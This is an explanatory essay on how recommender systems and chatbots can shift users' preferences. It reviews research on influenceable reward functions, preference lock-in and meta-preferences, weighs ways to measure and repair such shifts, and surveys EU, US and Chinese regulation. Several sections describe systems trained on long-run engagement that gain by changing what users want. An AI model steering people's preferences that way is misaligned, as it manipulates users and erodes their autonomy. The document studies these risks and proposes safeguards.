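That verdict seems too quick. A platform could have great power to influence its users and still give them a reliable way to say no. The fan pressed play herself, and the result of Ammann's test depends on whether the feed would have changed if the fan had said on Saturday that she'd had enough. Researchers can check this without knowing what anyone was thinking, which makes Ammann's test the most practical of the four. Kaplan and colleagues provided this kind of evidence when they audited TikTok and found that users' signals changed the feed only temporarily.

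A commenter who had worked on the 2022 paper about induced preference shifts objected that Ammann made the problem sound as if it came from firms seeking profit. The commenter argued that even a firm that wanted only the best for its users would not know how to specify which changes in them were legitimate. Ammann largely agreed, and added that the pressure to make people predictable comes from prediction together with the commercial setting.

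### When the judge has changed too

The fan approves of her devotion now, but on the Friday she might have found devoted fans slightly ridiculous. Since then she has watched dozens of videos in which fans explain why devotion is admirable. If the feed gave her both her love of the singer and the standard by which she approves of it, her approval is weak evidence in the feed's favour. Asking whether she also endorses that standard doesn't help, because the weekend's viewing may have shaped that answer too.

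This circularity affects some tests more than others. It affects Frankfurt's most, since that test relies entirely on what she endorses today. Christman's test concerns the past, but she is already a fan when she looks back at the weekend and sees nothing to resist. Ammann's test is partly protected, because whether a control works is a fact about the platform, but if she no longer wants to change course, she won't use even an excellent control. Elster's test is affected least, since it depends on what was available to her, but it is also the least informative about her case.

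Schools have the same problem, since a teacher who gets a pupil to love poetry also teaches her the standards that later make her grateful for it. If we accepted only the judgment of someone whose standards nothing had shaped, we would rule out nearly everything anyone values. It seems more reasonable to ask that the standards come from somewhere other than the process under review. If the woman already believed before that Friday that enthusiasm makes life better, her approval counts for more than if she learned this from the videos. The circularity therefore gets worse as the feed supplies more of her outlook. If it gave her only a liking for one singer, she can still judge that liking by standards that mostly came from elsewhere.

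In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think that recommenders should learn what users want to want. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. People also have wishes about their future tastes (one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them) and about what should be allowed to change them. Most people welcome changes they make themselves through learning or practice, but object to changes someone else makes without their permission.

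They suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user should ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. On the Friday, the woman would have read that these videos tend to make people devoted to the singer, and decided whether to go on. She would then have consented before the change, which deals with the circularity better than approval a year later. But no published system can make such predictions reliably, and she may not have been able to imagine what being a fan is like.

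Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. They concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then obtain their genuine consent to everything else, but they leave open how easy that would be. Evidence that people regret their evenings on social media suggests that recommenders haven't fully done this.

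In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead stop treating preferences as the final standard. They accept that some changes in preference are improvements. If the woman came to love the singer after learning that she writes her own songs, her new preference is better informed than the old one. But preferences that change through drift, a deliberate decision or adaptation to circumstances need not become more rational. Adding up a person's preferences over her lifetime doesn't solve this, because someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each period.

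They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. Their main example is a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects other people, and lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them. For a music feed, one might borrow the standards of a good record-shop assistant, who may well turn a customer into a fan but wouldn't hide the other records.

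Negotiating the standards brings in judges whom the feed hasn't influenced, including people who have never used it. But "without manipulating" is itself one of the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to settle what the standards require, so people would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. If nearly all the negotiators had used similar feeds for years, the feeds would again be judged by people they had influenced, though the negotiators would at least have to give each other reasons.

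### A reward that the system can change

Philosophers have long argued about changing selves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formulate the problem in the mathematics engineers use to train AI systems.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. A system in state $s$ takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, $\theta$, for the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences and anything else that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and moods. The system's action can change $\theta$ as well as the world:

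$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps that occur while the person is in another state. A casual listener can therefore have an opinion about how the system should treat them if they become a fan and, after becoming one, about how it should have treated them before.

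In a two-state example, the system can either push the singer's videos or leave the woman alone. Pushing makes her a fan the next day, or keeps her one. Leaving her alone makes her a casual listener the next day. The scores are the ones Carroll and colleagues use for a story about conspiracy theories:

| | Leave her alone | Push the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the casual listener | 10 | −100 |
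| Score from the fan | −100 | 100 |

She starts as a casual listener, and the system acts on three days. If it pushes every day, she is a casual listener on the first day and a fan from then on. Her initial self scores this at −100 three times, or −300. Her final self, a fan, scores it at 100 three times, or 300. If each day gets its score from the self she is on that day, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The same method gives the scores for two other policies:

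| Policy | Initial self | Final self | Current self on each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never push | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Push on days 2 and 3 | −190 | 100 | 10 |
| Push every day | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Never pushing scores 30 in every column because she stays a casual listener throughout. Yet it ranks first by the initial self's scores, second by the current self's and last by the final self's. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every self the person could become.

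The last column is roughly what a recommender maximises when engineers train it on long-run engagement, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Over two days, pushing would total 0 and leaving her alone 20, so the system would leave her alone. Over three days or more, turning her into a fan gives the higher total, so the system would do that instead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could have been without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

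A second story has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would want the system to keep Bob, in the first story, away from conspiracy theories, but would be happy for it to nudge Diana. Because the numbers are the same in both stories, no formula that uses only the numbers can give both results.

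Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, and find a fault in each:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Changing the person often pays over a long period |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Changing her can pay even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | It can lock in her first wants, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
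| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | It can favour clickbait, and the system is less capable |
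| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Somebody must choose, and the system may still lead her away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Often only inaction qualifies |

Serving the initial self can backfire, as in one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his initial self would have wanted it to.

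Their own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system act only if every self the person could become considers the action at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that qualify, it picks one that no other improves on for all the selves. In the example, the casual listener likes being left alone best, so she vetoes everything else. The fan would score three days of inaction at −300, but that doesn't count against inaction, because a self can veto only actions.

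A prior breach makes the initial self a worse guide. Suppose the woman is already a fan when engineers start to measure what she wants. Her initial self now scores pushing the videos every day at 300 and never pushing them at −300. The objective that protected her when she started as a casual listener now keeps her a fan, and if her interest faded by itself, the system would push the videos again to satisfy her recorded preferences. Asking her again every few months might not help, because she will ask to stay a fan as long as the system keeps her one.

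These are toy examples with invented scores, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The model also has no direct way to express meta-preferences, because no reward function can score the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective gives a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

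### Learning from people who have already changed

Chatbots, like recommenders, learn partly from people's choices. People compare two answers, a model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly.

Suppose raters now prefer an indignant answer to a measured one 60% of the time, but would have done so only 40% of the time without years of ranked feeds. (Both figures are invented, and nobody has shown that feeds have changed raters in this way.) A model that learns perfectly from their ratings will predict 60%, so it will preserve the effect of the feeds. Ten times as many ratings would only make that estimate more precise. Averaging over many raters evens out individual quirks, but it can't remove a change they have all undergone.

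Ratings may be somewhat safer than clicks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge replies by a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than by how much they enjoy them. A rater who has come to enjoy indignant replies can still notice that a calmer one is more accurate. That no longer helps if her idea of a helpful reply has changed along with her taste.

The chatbot then talks to millions of people, some of whom supply the next round of ratings. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. In their model, an AI and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes her own observations, reports her overall belief to the AI, and hears back a summary of everyone's reports. She treats the summary as independent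 evidence, although it already includes her own earlier report, so she counts her own evidence twice and passes the error on in her next report.

Let $N$ be the number of people plus the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

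$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is roughly the factor by which old confidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI and back. Above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new observations add only a fixed amount each round and soon stop mattering. The group's early errors then become permanent. With 100 people, the group finds the truth when both weights are 0.09, which gives a product of 0.81, but locks in an error when both are 0.11, which gives 1.21.

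The threshold looks very easy to cross in a large population, but Qiu and colleagues note that as the group behind a source grows, people tend to trust the source less per member of that group. With one person and one personalised AI, the weights must multiply to more than 1, so at least one of the two would have to trust the other more than itself. On this model, a private loop needs far more trust to lock in than a shared one.

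The researchers also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, but it got its views from the group. After 200 rounds on questions from a Reddit debating forum, their opinions had clustered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people got no new outside evidence, and because one model played every part, some of the agreement may reflect its biases.

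The real-world evidence comes from a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and older versions of ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newly trained version. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

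This is suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. What people type to a chatbot also depends on what they need it for, so their messages could become less varied without their beliefs changing in the same way. And the theory is about questions that have a right answer, such as those about inflation, while it's much less clear what it would mean for a population to be wrong about a singer.

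### Limits on how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran think trying to prevent AI systems from influencing preferences is hopeless, and propose governing the influence instead. They describe preferences as having layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. They object that Carroll and colleagues leave these layers out, and that ParetoUD would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. Under their own proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system would try to improve a person's well-being over time within five limits.

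The limits are easiest to see with the fan:

- *Inner coherence*: the system shouldn't set her layers of preference against each other, for instance by feeding a passion for concerts that uses up the money she is saving for her children.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end of the period, she should not regret how it went.
- *Bounded influence*: the system may move her preferences only so far, and so fast, from the course they would otherwise have taken.
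- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, such as by spreading an invented feud between the singer and a rival.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep other options open to her.

Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the system has already shaped the woman who is judging. Combining it with bounded influence helps. If the system can't change her preferences much, she will still have much in common with her earlier self when she looks back.

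The mathematics of that limit needs work. Kanwal and Tran write $\Delta_\theta(t)$ for the distance at time $t$ between her expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, and require

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

They intend the second condition to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, however quickly the gap opened. In the tilt model, the feed moves someone's interest in baking by 0.4 percentage points in the first week and by 20 eventually. A 10-point cap would allow this drift for about 34 weeks before stopping it, but would also allow a 9-point jump in one weekend. The first condition adds up the gap over the whole period, so a lasting change that the person welcomes counts toward the limit every week, as much as an unwelcome change of the same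 size.

Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and report no experiment. They leave open how to represent the layers, how to measure conflict and regret, how large $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ should be, and which baseline to use, and they say each choice involves a value judgment. They acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without the system is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but a poor guide when someone's course already includes addiction or violence, because keeping them close to it would preserve the harm.

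## Protection before and after a breach

A limit on how far a system may shift people's preferences has to be measured from a starting point, which a breach would already have moved. The right protection therefore depends on how much feeds have already changed what people want. Since nobody has settled that, it helps to consider what protection would be sensible under each of three answers, and the consequences of acting on the wrong one.

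### Three answers and their costliest mistakes

If no reversal has happened, feeds affect what people choose and some of what they believe, but most wants still come from elsewhere. Protection would then mean preserving everything that competes with the feed, such as friends, schools, rival platforms and time offline. Present preferences would be a sound baseline, so researchers could measure whether each new recommender moves people away from them. The worst mistake would be to assume a breach and try to repair it, because that would override tastes people formed in the ordinary way and give somebody the power to override them again.

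In a partial reversal, feeds dominate and steer some wants, or the wants of some people, but not others. People can still object to what they are shown, and that ability most needs protecting. Researchers should record both what people engage with and what they say they want, separately for each subject and group, because averages can hide large shifts in a small group. If feeds had moved 5% of users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average shift would be only 0.05 standard deviations. The worst mistake in a partial reversal is to keep treating engagement as the measure of what people want. This discards what people say they want, the one signal that still conflicts with the feed, and each round of training may then weaken that conflict further.

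If the reversal is far advanced, most users want what their feeds select and approve of wanting it, so asking them will reveal only that they are content. Protection must then cover whatever the feeds have not reached: people who have never used one, old surveys, and records from before the systems spread. Researchers have to compare users with these people and records to measure the change. The worst mistake is to adopt present preferences as the baseline, because every safeguard built on it would then protect the preferences that the breach produced.

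### Predicting a shift before launch

The most developed plan for prevention, from Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, has three steps for a company to complete before it launches a new recommender.

The company begins by learning how its users' preferences move. It has logs of what each user saw and chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her current preferences, and its training rewards estimates that predict her next choice well. Preferences never appear in the logs, so the method needs an assumption about how they lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues use

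$$P(\text{she picks } x) \propto P(x \text{ in the feed}) \cdot e^{\beta\,(x \cdot u)}$$

where $u$ is her list of preferences, $x$ is the matching list for an item, and $\beta$ is how consistently she picks what she likes. Suppose her feed offers two items equally often, and she values one at 1 and the other at 0. With $\beta = 1$ she picks the better one 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ she does so 98% of the time.

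Next, before any real user sees the new recommender, the company forecasts how her preferences would develop under it. Starting from her history, the company generates the feed the new system would show her, uses the network to predict her choice, adds that prediction to her history, and repeats. It runs this simulation many times to produce the forecast.

Finally, the company penalises shifts that leave a "safe" region. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They pick some paths they trust and measure how far the forecast departs from them. One path is for the user to keep her initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice, since people change all the time. The other is the path she would have taken if the feed had shown her items at random. They call this her natural preference shift. Ideally it would be the path of someone who could consider all the content there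 is, and the random feed is a practical stand-in. The distance from a safe path is

$$D = \sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \right)$$

which adds up, over everything she chose, how much more she values it than she would have on the safe path. If a weekend of recommendations leaves a fan valuing each of sixty videos at 0.9, and on a random feed she would have valued them at 0.2, the distance is $60 \times 0.7 = 42$.

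Subtracting both penalties from engagement amounts to scoring each chosen item three times: by the preferences the user has now, those she began with, and those she would have had with a random feed. The researchers weighted the three scores equally.

They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees and drifted towards whatever tastes would pay off, given what they expected the feed to show. Near two other points on the circle, users chose more consistently, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving people there. The network trained on 7,500 short histories and inferred preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules of change. The table gives the scores of four recommenders, using the users' true preferences:

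| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next response only, with penalties | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without penalties got the most engagement, but the items it chose would have had slightly negative value to users if their tastes had not changed. With penalties, the same kind of system chose items that suited users on all three measures.

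The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% (5.28 against 7.49), a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalised system scored lower than even the one that considered only the next response. Companies choose between recommenders on differences of a fraction of a percent, so few would adopt the penalty unless its weight were much smaller or a regulator required it.

A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so it would also have to rely on the network for the scores. In the simulation, the network ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly but scored the long-horizon recommender without penalties too high, giving it a total of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. An auditor using the network would therefore have approved the right system but underestimated the harm caused by the other.

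The researchers set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and they say not every real system will do so. They also expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways than in the simulation, for instance because people learn something about the world. Different sets of preferences can also predict the same choices, so a system can predict clicks well and still misjudge what people want.

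### When the logs come from people who have already changed

Every step of this method uses records of people who were already using a recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that if earlier systems have pushed people's tastes to an extreme, a forecast that starts from those tastes will miss the damage.

In the tilt model, the woman's feed has raised her interest in baking from 10% to 30%. If the company records 30% as her initial preference, a new feed that keeps it at 30% receives no penalty, while one that lets it fade back to 10% is penalised for a 20-point shift.

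The random feed doesn't solve this. Its path also starts at 30%, and it doesn't lead back to 10%. If 2% of the videos on the platform are about baking, a random feed is 2% baking, and with the earlier figures for the pull of the feed (0.08) and of everything else (0.02) her interest settles at

$$\frac{0.08 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 10\%}{0.08 + 0.02} = 3.6\%$$

If earlier recommenders had rewarded baking so well that video makers devoted a quarter of the platform's videos to it, she would settle at 22%. The "natural" path depends on the catalogue, which past ranking has partly shaped.

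The network's model of how people respond to content has the same origin. Someone who has had a ranked feed for ten years may find a random feed unbearable, while someone who has never had a ranked feed might browse the random one happily. Logs from the first person are therefore little help in predicting how the second would respond.

In the appendix, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to "turn back time". A second network estimates a user's earliest preferences from her later behaviour, and the company then simulates how those preferences would have developed if she had used a different recommender from the start. This could work well for someone whose logs go back to her first session. But the later the behaviour, the less information it carries about her earliest preferences. In the tilt model, two women with the same surroundings who start 20 points apart are only 0.1 points apart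 after five years with the same tilted feed. Even unlimited data from the fifth year would not be enough to tell which woman had started where.

The logs also never contain the right answer, because nobody has lived through both histories. A user's first session on one platform tends to come after years on another. To use this method, a company would have to keep its oldest records, despite good privacy reasons for deleting them.

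### Finding someone to compare with

Since logs can't supply a clean baseline, researchers need people who differ in how much ranking they have had.

The strongest design randomly assigns new accounts to an unranked feed and keeps them there for a long time. The length matters because, in the tilt model, the gap between the ranked and unranked groups grows from 2.6 points after seven weeks to 13 after a year. Companies could do this easily, but use fell among Facebook users with chronological feeds, which suggests that some people in the unranked group would lose interest and leave. Those who stayed might no longer be comparable with the ranked group.

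Such a group can also understate the effect, because friends who use the system still influence its members. If half the pull from the rest of the woman's life comes from such friends, the full shift is 40 points, from 10% to 50%. If she alone had an unranked feed, her friends would still bring her to 30%. The experiment would show a difference of 20 points, half the true effect.

New users are a better starting point than existing ones because researchers can question them before their first session. Few adults in rich countries are new to recommenders, however, and someone who joins TikTok after ten years on YouTube is new only to TikTok. Age limits may create more new users. According to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, Australia, France, Spain and several other countries have restricted children's access to social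 media or signalled that they will. A 14-year-old without an account still hears about the videos from classmates, but she has had much less exposure than most people. Questioning her at 14 and again at 16 would not be enough to show what recommenders changed, because teenagers change quickly anyway. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescence raises people's sensitivity to rewards and to their peers. It would be more useful to compare teenagers of the same age in countries with different limits.

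A staggered launch can capture the influence of friends. If a platform introduces a new ranking one region at a time, in random order, whole communities get it at the same time. Comparing regions then captures what people pass on to each other and part of how local video makers respond. However, this measures only the effect of the new ranking, not the effect of the old one. Companies also tend to choose the order for business reasons, which makes the regions harder to compare.

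Surveys from before recommenders spread are the only direct evidence of what people wanted then. But wants change for many reasons. Kanwal and Tran describe large international surveys in which values differ between generations, and the differences follow economic security and the stability of institutions. A change since 2005 may therefore not be due to feeds. Old surveys are more useful for ruling out effects. If the share of people who want children has barely changed, feeds probably haven't moved it much in one direction, although they could have pushed different people in opposite directions or offset some other trend. Earlier surveys didn't cover most of what feeds show, such as short comedy videos.

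Comparing users of different platforms is the weakest design because people choose their platforms, but it can still provide a clue about steering. If interest in a subject grows on every platform whose formula rewards it, and doesn't grow among similar people elsewhere, the formula is a plausible cause.

None of these comparisons shows what a world without recommenders would look like. Researchers can use randomised groups to measure recommenders' influence from now on, and old surveys to set rough limits on their earlier influence.

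### Ways back

Switching off the ranking is the easiest remedy to offer, but it may do little alone. On X, people who switched it off kept their views, possibly because they still followed the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Even where switching it off works, it only removes the algorithm's push, so recovery could be as slow as in the tilt model.

Resetting a recommendation history clears what the system has learned about a person but doesn't change the person herself. If she still wants baking videos, the system will learn that again from her first few choices. A reset is most useful when the problem is that the system's picture of her is wrong or out of date. After the sleep-reminder campaign, for example, a reset would have removed whatever part of the lasting effect came from the system's memory.

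A review of followed accounts would address the most likely weakness of the off switch. The platform has a record of which accounts a user began to follow after it recommended them. It could list these accounts, with the date she followed each one and the number of its posts she has opened since, and let her keep or drop each one. This would take little work, but it would not change opinions she has already formed from reading those accounts.

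Leaving the platform removes both the ranking and the accounts, but a short break may not change much. In the 2020 experiment that paid people to use their apps less, most of the reduction disappeared within weeks of the last payment. Students would, on average, have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together, so members of a school class or group of friends might find a break much easier to take together than alone.

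Friends who stay behind limit what leaving can achieve. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who notice their opinions drifting and click less in response. If a user clicks, her next opinion is

$$\alpha x_0 + \beta n + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, r$$

where $x_0$ is her innate opinion, $n$ is the average opinion of her friends and $r$ is the position of the recommended item. If she doesn't click, the last term disappears and the other two take over its weight. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, with her innate opinion at 0, her friends at 0.6 and the recommendation at 1. Clicking puts her at 0.38, and not clicking puts her at about 0.23. Ignoring the feed undoes roughly two fifths of the shift, and her friends, who still click, maintain the rest.

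In the same model, a user can protect herself by lowering her chance of clicking each time her opinion moves too far from her innate one. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her innate opinion, that chance falls to zero. The model assumes that her innate opinion never changes and that she knows how far she is from it. After a breach, she may not know what her innate opinion was or how far she has moved from it. Someone who started to watch for drift only this year would measure it from an opinion the feed had already changed.

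Ranking by stated preference relies on whatever judgment people have kept, so it suits a partial reversal, in which people can still say they would like less of something they keep watching. If the reversal is far advanced, their answers will match their clicks and the feed will hardly change. Ranking by stated preference may also work faster than removing the ranking, because a different selection of posts can counteract an earlier influence, whereas removing the ranking leaves that to people's experiences outside the feed. When researchers demoted hostile political posts on X, people's feelings towards the other party changed within about a week.

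A platform could reserve a fixed share of each feed for varied items to help people find tastes the feed has kept them from discovering. It would not need to know anyone's original tastes to do this.

### Whether repair is more of the same

One objection to repair is that it also shapes preferences, only toward a different target. A platform that tried to lower the woman's interest in baking from 30% to 10% would be doing deliberately what critics accuse it of doing by accident. The 10% would be a guess, and she may love baking. The people who choose the target also have no better claim to do so than the engineers who wrote the ranking formula.

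Kanwal and Tran point out that societies shape preferences on purpose all the time. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Bioethicists treat autonomous preferences differently from those that arise under coercion or illness. These examples show that deliberate shaping can be legitimate, but they don't help much with the baking example, because nobody has shown that 30% is a harmful amount of baking. Smoking, by contrast, kills people, and most smokers have heard that it does.

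The better reply is that a repair can restore users' options without choosing what they should want. The platform could stop the tilt, tell the woman about it, show her a wider range of videos for a while, and give her controls that work. If she still gave baking 30% of her interest a year later, the repair would have succeeded as fully as if she had dropped to 10%. If the platform were instead aiming for a particular taste, it would count the 30% as a failure and keep going. Outsiders can therefore check whether the people running the repair have set a target for where users should end up.

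The reply is incomplete because a feed has limited room, so adding folk music pushes something else out, and somebody must decide what counts as a wider range. The circularity that weakens a user's approval of her own tastes affects that decision too. Dividing the decision among several parties reduces the risk. In *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, a post about how societies could get stuck with bad ideas, Lamerton advises against remedies that suppress disagreement or put one central authority in charge of content. Lamerton worries that the result of central control will follow the authority's incentives, and this applies to a repair programme as much as to a company that wants to keep people watching.

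### Acting before the answer is known

Some measures are worth taking whichever answer is right, and others could do serious harm if the guess behind them is wrong:

| Measure | No reversal | Partial reversal | Far advanced reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep random new accounts on an unranked feed for a year or more | Early warning | Shows which subjects and groups it affects | Shows part of the effect |
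| Record which follows began with a recommendation | Cheap and seldom needed | Helps people undo them | Helps the few who look |
| Provide an off switch and a reset that last | Harmless | Helps people who object | Few will want them |
| Reserve part of the feed for varied items | Slightly less engagement | Reveals missed tastes | Works without anyone asking for it |
| Rank by stated preference | Modest gain | Probably the best remedy | Changes little |
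| Penalise moves away from present preferences | Good protection | Protects some bad shifts | Protects the breach |
| Steer people to an estimated earlier taste | Does harm | Risky | Might help, on a guess |

The measures in the top four rows are safe to take now. They mostly involve sacrificing a little engagement and keeping some records. Random groups are the most urgent because a platform that doesn't set aside an unranked group this year can't later find out what this year's ranking did. The penalty could also be safe if the platform used the random groups, rather than its ordinary users, to estimate how preferences would have developed.

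### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms don't have to make this version the default, but it lets individuals opt out of recommendations based on profiling, which is a weak form of repair.

The act also requires these platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This is the kind of prevention Carroll and colleagues want. But the listed risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and mental well-being, and not changes in what people want, so a platform can complete an assessment without checking whether its ranking causes such changes.

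The act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. They could examine old logs or find out which accounts people followed after a recommendation. The act doesn't require platforms to run experiments, so it can't give researchers the randomly assigned groups that logs lack.

Children get more protection. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that platforms open to minors must ensure a high level of safety for them, and that guidelines from July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed going further with the EU KIDS Act, which would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Smalley reports that children between 13 and 15 could have only "mini accounts" under their parents' control, with an hour of screen time a day. Most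 coverage concentrated on the age limit, but Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, notes that the draft has over 40 articles and includes binding design rules for social networks, video platforms, games and chatbots. The proposal is preventive because it would let people form more of their tastes before they meet a ranked feed.

For adults, the main proposal is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use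 the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Under the proposal, services would have to let users turn off features designed to encourage compulsive use. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the duty also covers features whose makers could reasonably have foreseen that effect. This matters for recommenders because they can steer people without anyone intending it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) adds that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Consumer law could therefore apply to scrolling even when the user buys nothing.

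It is less clear how far the article applies to ranking. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples of what it covers. A switch that turned off only those features would leave the order of the videos unchanged. Officials do see ranking as part of the problem. The South China Morning Post (2026), in *EU demands 'youth mode' to protect children from addictive social media features*, lists "highly personalised recommender systems" among the features at issue in a July demand. The Commission would also be able to update the article later without a new law.

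Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58% of respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in. The default matters more the further a reversal has gone, because fewer people would think to turn the features off. If the features were off by default, people would at least experience the service without them before deciding whether to turn them on.

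US states have concentrated on minors. California and New York both passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds", which they define broadly as feeds that select items using data about the user or her device. A platform may not give a minor such a feed without a parent's consent, though it may still show posts from accounts the minor follows. These laws are preventive, and unusual in targeting personalisation itself rather than autoplay or notifications. They don't require anyone to measure the effects of feeds, and they offer nothing to adults whose tastes may already have changed.

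Free-speech protections limit how far such laws can go. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the case continued. The court blocked a rule about hiding like counts and left individual companies free to argue that the law violates their rights as it applies to their own feeds.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, contain the closest thing to a legal right of repair. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. Deleting a tag is a partial reset, but it probably does less than the drafters hoped, because a system that works directly from a user's history, as X's now does, doesn't need tags. The rules also include some prevention, by forbidding models that lead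 users into addiction or excessive spending, and some measurement, by requiring providers to review their algorithms regularly.

The same rules require providers to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". The objection to preference shaping applies to this kind of repair, because it changes the recommender's ends but leaves its power over users in place. If a Chinese user turns off personalisation, her recommendations no longer depend on the company's profile of her tastes, but the provider must still promote what the state considers good for her.
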